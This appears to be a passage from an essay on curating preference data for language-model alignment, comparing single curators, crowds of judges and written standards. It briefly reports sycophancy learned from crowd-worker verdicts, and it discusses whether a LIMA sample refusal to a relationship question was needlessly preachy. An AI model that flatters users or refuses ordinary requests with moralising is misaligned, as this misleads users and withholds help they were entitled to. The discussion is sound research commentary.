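If two groups of people want different things, models trained on their separate verdicts should differ too. Findeis and colleagues tried a version of this experiment that takes less compute, giving a judge model the principles recovered from each group's verdicts instead of training on the verdicts. Their data came from PRISM, whose participants rated many models' responses on contested subjects. People born in one region liked Mistral-7B more than average, and people born in another disliked Llama-2-7B more than average.

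The researchers recovered principles from 30 pairs in which the first group preferred Mistral and 80 in which the second rejected Llama. The first group's principles favoured concise responses, while the second group's often favoured more detail. Each set helped the judge model reproduce the verdicts of the group it came from, but not those of the other group.

This is weaker evidence of a cultural difference than it seems. Mistral won every pair in the first set, so anything typical of its writing, such as brevity, would look like the group's taste. The researchers also had too little data to test the principles on new pairs. They caution that someone could pick whichever explanation suits a prejudice about a group.

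Full training experiments can also show what is lost when the judges change. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) reports trade-offs involving safety, inclusivity and model behaviour when developers train for a range of values.

The invented project could compare its two judges' verdicts by using DPO to train two copies of the model on the 60 disputed pairs, with the chosen and rejected labels reversed for the second copy. Fine-tuning one model on each judge's picks would be a weak test, because 80 of the curator's 112 picks are also among the second judge's 108. With DPO, both copies are trained on the same texts, so any lasting difference between them must come from the judges' verdicts or from random variation in training. If each judge prefers the model trained on their own verdicts and outsiders are evenly split,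 the dispute was probably about taste. If outsiders and both judges prefer the same model, one judge probably noticed something the other missed. Sixty pairs may be too few to change a model noticeably, in which case the dispute hardly matters for training.

### One curator, many judges or a written standard

The best argument for a single skilled curator is that good writing needs consistent decisions. If one annotator rewards brevity and another rewards thoroughness, the model is trained on contradictory examples and may learn a bland average. Zhou and colleagues report that a consistent answer format generally improved their model in early tests. A skilled curator also notices errors that others miss. The crowd workers had trouble with difficult misconceptions, which shows that adding more people does not make up for a lack of knowledge.

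LIMA's consistency came from a group of researchers agreeing on a tone, not from one person. Expertise is also a limited argument for trusting a curator. A lawyer may know better than a tenant whether the landlord owes the deposit, but has no special authority over how friendly the tenant should be.

People who favor using many judges can reply that a model serves strangers, who should have some say in how it treats them. This argument holds even if the group's judgments are no more accurate than the curator's. A larger group also dilutes individual quirks, so one person's dislike of exclamation marks has less effect on how the model writes.

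Dilution, like majority voting, doesn't remove quirks that people share. Findeis and colleagues applied their recovered principles to large collections of verdicts from many people. In comparisons where only one response had a numbered list, the rule "pick the numbered list" matched 62.3% of the verdicts in one collection and 71.6% in another. The sycophancy that Sharma and colleagues found also came from thousands of ordinary choices by crowd workers.

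The third option is to write the standard down. If the rule is "keep to the word limit, then prefer the more accurate response, then the more polite one", anyone can look for verdicts that break it, and critics can object to the rule instead of guessing at it. A written rule also lasts after the curator leaves. But somebody still has to write and interpret it, and Sencar and colleagues' experts often disagreed about individual answers even though they shared a detailed framework.

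A written standard gives a small team the most benefit for the least effort, because it lets others check a lone curator's choices. The team can draft the standard before judging, then infer principles from the first hundred verdicts and compare them with the draft. An inferred rule that is missing from the draft, such as "prefer the response that sets a deadline", is either a gap in the standard or a habit to correct. Experts can then settle questions of fact, and a sample of likely users can settle questions of taste. If those users disagree, the standard should specify whose preference the model will follow by default.

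### When the value is the specification

Reader ratings can show which deposit email is firmer, but they can't settle whether the firmer one is better, because there is no answer key for how firm the email should be. For example, if twenty readers rate the firmness of each email from 1 to 7, and the baseline averages 2.5 and the revision averages 5, the revision is firmer whatever the curator thinks.

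Measuring results also requires a value judgment, because someone has to choose which results matter. The team could find out which email gets more deposits returned, but that would treat the money as the only goal.

One of LIMA's sample responses shows how easily a value can be mistaken for quality. A user with a crush on a colleague asks how to get him to leave his girlfriend. The model replies that breaking up a happy couple is unethical and suggests focusing on their own life instead. Zhou and colleagues present this as a safe response. Many readers would agree, and others would find it preachy because the request was unkind but hardly dangerous. Fact-checking wouldn't settle the disagreement. The model's training set included 13 carefully written refusals, so a few people's sense of when to refuse helped shape its answers.

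When curated examples teach a chosen value, such as a default tone, it makes no sense to ask whether the curator's choices track an independent quality. Solaiman and Dennison were open about this when they wrote down their positions before training on them. The team can still check whether the examples follow the stated value, whether people who didn't write the standard can apply it, and whether training on it makes the model less accurate. It can also test whether the trained model drops the default tone when a user asks for another one. For example, others can't verify a curator's claim that a firm email is "better", but they can verify that it fits a tone guide that asks for firmness.

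Labeling these examples separately from factual corrections also helps. A later team that wants a gentler model can then remove the firm emails from the training data and keep the corrected dates.
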